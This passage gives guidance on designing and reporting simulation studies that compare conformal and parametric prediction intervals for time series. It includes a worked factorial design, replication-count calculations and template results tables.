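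Testing every interval method on the same forecasts can hide differences between whole procedures. EnbPI trains its own ensemble of forecasters, and a parametric method can fit its model to data that split conformal prediction has to hold back, an advantage that disappears when both use the same forecasts. A complete study therefore needs two comparisons, one of interval methods on the same forecasts and one of whole procedures that start from the same raw data.

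Equal information also includes what the researcher tells each method. Ebrahim and colleagues gave the classical methods the true length of the seasonal cycle but gave TimesFM-3 only the numbers. This is realistic, since analysts usually know that their data are monthly, but it gives the classical methods an advantage that readers should know about.

*Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) warns that tuning a new method extensively while leaving its competitors at their defaults biases the result. Using the defaults for every method can also be unfair, as with the two-window default in statsforecast. It is better to try the same number of settings for each method on a separate set of simulated series, then fix the best setting before the main test. Also reporting results with the default settings shows users what they would get without tuning.

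### Reference intervals and processes

A simulation should include an ideal interval, computed from the true distribution of the next value, to show how much narrower the other intervals could be. For example, if a split conformal interval is 10% wider than a parametric interval, but the ideal interval is only 1% narrower than the parametric one, there is little room to improve on the parametric interval's width.

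A fair comparison should also include a simple baseline. Thiébaut and colleagues compared their correction methods with an analysis that ignored the measurement error. On average, the Bayesian and regression-calibration methods did worse than making no correction. Comparing only the correction methods could not have shown this. For prediction intervals, the last-value conformal interval and the ordinary normal formula are natural baselines.

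A fair comparison should include data-generating processes that suit each kind of method, so that the choice of processes doesn't determine the conclusion. Normal errors and a correctly specified model favour the parametric formula, especially when data are scarce. Skewed or heavy-tailed errors favour conformal methods, and a sudden change favours methods that adapt. The comparison should also test several nominal levels, because a normal interval can have the right coverage at 95% and too little at 99%. It should test several horizons, because a method may apply its one-step width to every horizon.

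### Reporting coverage and width

Researchers should report coverage separately for each setting, since an average over settings can hide opposite errors. Within a setting, they can group outcomes by features of the situation, such as the time since a break. Grouping outcomes by interval width can mislead, because an interval that is too narrow by chance is also more likely to miss. Morris and colleagues simulated 30,000 correctly constructed 95% confidence intervals and found coverage of 91.5% in the third with the smallest estimated standard errors and 98.0% in the third with the largest.

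Widths should be compared only between methods with similar coverage, and even then a narrower interval isn't always better. Min and colleagues exploited this with random empty intervals, but a method can also produce misleadingly narrow intervals by accident. When the exponential errors from the earlier SPCI example are shifted to have a mean of zero, a symmetric 90% interval around the forecast is 11% narrower than the interval between the true 5% and 95% points (2.61 against 2.94). Both have the same coverage, but the symmetric interval's expected interval score is 16% worse (4.61 against 3.97). All of the symmetric interval's misses lie above its upper limit, so a table should give the misses on each side separately.

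Widths and scores depend on the units of the data, so averaging them over series lets the series with the largest values dominate. Bartoš and colleagues suggest ranks or relative scores instead. In a simulation, the natural choice is to divide by the ideal interval's width or score in the same setting. With real data, researchers often divide by the typical size of past changes, but that divisor can be unreliable. On their seasonal ARIMA process, Ebrahim and colleagues found that it varied between replications by about a third with 24 observations and by 9% with 200. On their seasonal smoothing process, it varied by 34% to 44% at every series length.

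Some methods will fail on some series, for example because a model doesn't converge. Leaving out those series favours the method that failed, since they are often the hardest ones. The study should report how often each method failed and what was used instead. One option is to fall back on a simpler model, as a user would. The study should also count infinite intervals separately.

A comparison should report separate running times for tuning, fitting, calibrating and issuing each forecast, since a method can be slow at one stage and take almost no time at another.

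### Checks before the main run

Each program should first run on independent errors, where theory gives the correct coverage and a mismatch points to a bug. For example, split conformal prediction with a 90% target should cover 90.3% of outcomes on average with 30 past errors and 90.1% with 100. Independent data won't reveal every fault, so an adaptive method should also run on a drifting series, where its long-run guarantee must still hold.

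Reusing random numbers across replications can also cause errors. Morris and colleagues describe a researcher who stores the generator's state after each draw and starts each replication from the next stored state. If a dataset uses four random numbers, the second dataset repeats three of the first one's. The replications look independent but aren't, so the estimated Monte Carlo error is wrong. Setting the seed once at the start avoids this. However, some programs, including those for bootstrapping or random forests, may reset the seed internally, which would give every replication the same random draws.

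A protocol written before the main run should fix the processes, methods, settings, measures, number of replications and rules for judging the results. Ebrahim and colleagues listed five hypotheses in advance but no decision rules, so they had to judge afterwards which ones the results supported. Pawel and colleagues recommend protocols but concede that a researcher could still run the study first and register the plan later. Public code and a dated record of every change make this harder.

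### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know when conformal intervals are better than parametric ones and how much each extra feature of a conformal method adds. A suitable process is

Yₜ = μₜ + Zₜ, with Zₜ = φZₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) × ηₜ

where ηₜ is an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor √(1 − φ²) keeps the variance of the series at 1 for every φ. A forecaster who ignores the past therefore faces equally large errors whatever the dependence, and any narrowing of the intervals shows how much a method gains from using it.

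The factors are:

- **Dependence:** φ is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.
- **Shape of the errors:** normal, t with 3 degrees of freedom divided by √3, or exponential minus 1.
- **Break:** the level μₜ stays at 0, or it rises to 1 at the 101st test point.
- **Calibration errors:** the latest 30, 100 or 300.
- **Horizon:** 1 step or 12 steps.
- **Nominal level:** 80%, 90% or 99%.

Every series has 300 points for fitting, 300 for calibration and 300 for testing, plus 11 more so that the last test forecast can reach 12 steps ahead.

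The comparison needs two base forecasters. The first is an autoregression with a constant term, which leaves nearly independent one-step errors at every φ. If it were the only forecaster, the strength of dependence would hardly affect the results, as in the study by Stocker and colleagues. The second always forecasts the mean of the fitting data, so all the dependence remains in its errors. With normal errors and φ = 0.9, the ideal one-step 90% interval is 1.43 wide, but an interval around the mean has to be 3.29 wide unless the interval method can predict the forecaster's errors.

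Some coverage figures can be calculated in advance and also used to check the code. If a program wrongly uses the one-step width at 12 steps, its 90% intervals around the correct autoregression will cover 81% of outcomes for φ = 0.6 and 55% for φ = 0.9. After the break, a fixed 90% interval around the mean covers 74%. An interval around the autoregression covers 81% at φ = 0.3, 86% at 0.6 and 89% at 0.9, because the autoregression takes part of the new level from the latest value. The break is therefore a harder test at φ = 0.3 than at 0.9.

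The list of methods should let the researcher change one thing at a time:

| Method | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal interval from the true distribution | All methods | Room for improvement |
| Last value with ranked past changes at each horizon | All methods | Gain from fitting any model |
| Normal interval from the calibration errors | Fixed split conformal | Effect of assuming a normal shape |
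| Normal formula, model fitted to all past data | Normal interval from the calibration errors | Effect of not holding data back |
| Bootstrap from the same fitted model | Normal formula | Effect of using the model's own past errors |
| Split conformal, fixed width | Normal interval from the calibration errors | Effect of ranking the errors |
| Split conformal, updated after each outcome | Fixed split conformal | Value of new errors |
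| Weighted conformal, updated | Updated split conformal | Value of favouring recent errors |
| Adaptive conformal, updated | Updated split conformal | Value of moving the level |
| EnbPI | Updated split conformal | Value of the ensemble |
| SPCI | Updated split conformal | Value of predicting the errors |

All conformal methods should keep a separate set of errors for each horizon. With 30 errors, a conformal method that uses the ordinary rank cannot produce a finite 99% interval, and the table should show this instead of leaving out the setting.

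The protocol could include two decision rules. A method fails in a setting if its coverage is more than 2 percentage points below the nominal level after allowing for Monte Carlo error. Two methods count as equal if their average interval scores differ by less than 2%. Other thresholds would be reasonable if the researcher chooses them before seeing the results.

### How many replications

Morris and colleagues calculate the number of replications from the standard error that the researcher will accept. If each replication gives one hit or miss, the number is

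c(1 − c) / (standard error)²

where c is the expected coverage. A standard error of 0.5 percentage points at 95% coverage takes 1,900 replications.

In this design, each replication has 300 test outcomes that share one calibration set, so the earlier formula for independent errors applies. With 300 calibration errors and 90% coverage, the variance of one replication's coverage is 0.09 × (0.00333 + 0.00330) = 0.000597, where the first term in brackets comes from the test outcomes and the second from the calibration set. The standard deviation is 2.44 percentage points, so reducing the standard error of the average coverage to 0.25 points takes (2.44/0.25)², or about 95 replications.

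To estimate the standard error of coverage, the researcher should calculate coverage for each replication and divide the standard deviation of these figures by the square root of the number of replications. Treating all 28,500 test outcomes as independent would give a standard error of only 0.18 points, which is too small.

In a simulation, the researcher knows the process that generates the data and can calculate the exact probability that the next value falls inside each interval, instead of recording a hit or a miss. This removes nearly all the randomness from the test outcomes, so about 48 replications are enough.

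Dependence works in the other direction. If errors are correlated, hits and misses come in clusters, and 300 outcomes carry less information than 300 independent ones. The variance of the hit rate increases by a factor of

1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

where rⱼ is the correlation between hits j steps apart. For normal errors with φ = 0.9 around the mean forecast, r₁ is about 0.6 and the factor is about 6.8. For φ = 0.6, it is about 1.7. The calibration errors lose information at the same rate, so the number of replications rises by roughly the same factor. The table gives the number needed for a standard error of 0.25 points at the 90% level.

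| Calibration errors | Independent errors | φ = 0.6, mean forecast | φ = 0.9, mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 480 | 830 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 190 | 320 | 1,300 |
| 300 | 95 | 165 | 640 |

The figure for 30 errors at φ = 0.9 is only a rough guide, because those errors carry about as much information as four independent ones. Even a correctly specified autoregression leaves 12-step errors dependent, since successive errors share 11 of their 12 shocks. For φ = 0.9, the factor at 12 steps is nearly 5.

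A practical choice is 1,000 replications per setting, which gives a standard error of 0.08 points in the easiest settings and about 0.45 in the hardest. The design has 216 settings (18 processes, two forecasters, three calibration sizes and two horizons) and 64,800 test steps per replication. At 29 milliseconds per step, the slower SPCI code would need about 22 days on one thread or 16 hours on 32. The other methods would take far less time.

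The researcher should choose the number of replications based on the standard error. Pawel and colleagues point out that adding replications until one method is significantly better makes false findings more likely.

Comparing methods takes fewer replications than these figures suggest if all methods run on the same series. When a replication has an unusually calm calibration period, the methods all produce narrow intervals, and much of the error cancels in the differences between them. Suppose each method's average coverage has a standard error of 0.25 points. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of 0.35 points if they run on separate series, but 0.11 points if they run on the same series and their coverage has a correlation of 0.9 across replications.

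### The results table

The researcher can organise the results by what a forecaster would know in practice. Bartoš and colleagues distinguish features that users can observe from those that remain uncertain. A forecaster knows the horizon and the number of past errors, and can estimate their correlation, but doesn't know whether a break is coming. The tables should therefore have one section for each combination of observable features, showing how the results vary with the shape of the errors and the break.

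This example table covers a single setting, with φ = 0.6, heavy-tailed errors, no break, 100 calibration errors, one-step-ahead forecasts and the autoregression as the forecaster. The columns to the right of the three coverage columns are for 90% intervals, except the last, which is for 99% intervals. The heading of the real table should give the number of replications and the largest Monte Carlo standard error in each column.

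| Method | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 99% | Misses below / above | Width ÷ ideal | Score ÷ ideal | Score difference from updated split (95% interval) | Infinite intervals at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 5.0% / 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0% |
| Last value | | | | | | | | |
| Normal, calibration errors | | | | | | | | |
| Normal formula | | | | | | | | |
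| Bootstrap | | | | | | | | |
| Split conformal, fixed | | | | | | | | |
| Split conformal, updated | | | | | | | Reference | |
| Weighted | | | | | | | | |
| Adaptive | | | | | | | | |
| EnbPI | | | | | | | | |
| SPCI | | | | | | | | |

For settings with a break, the table should have three more columns for coverage over test points 1 to 100, 101 to 150 and 151 to 300. A method that recovers slowly will have low coverage in the middle column, whereas a single average over the whole test would mix the drop in coverage with the recovery.

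Computing costs belong in a separate table because they depend much more on the forecaster and the number of errors than on the shape of the distribution.

| Method | Fits of the forecaster | Tuning time | Fitting time | Calibration time | Time per new forecast | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | | | | | | |
| Split conformal, updated | | | | | | |
| Adaptive | | | | | | |
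| EnbPI | | | | | | |
| SPCI | | | | | | |

Computing times should come from repeated runs on one machine. The table heading should list the processor, the number of threads and the software versions, and whether the software replayed a stored history or received one outcome at a time.
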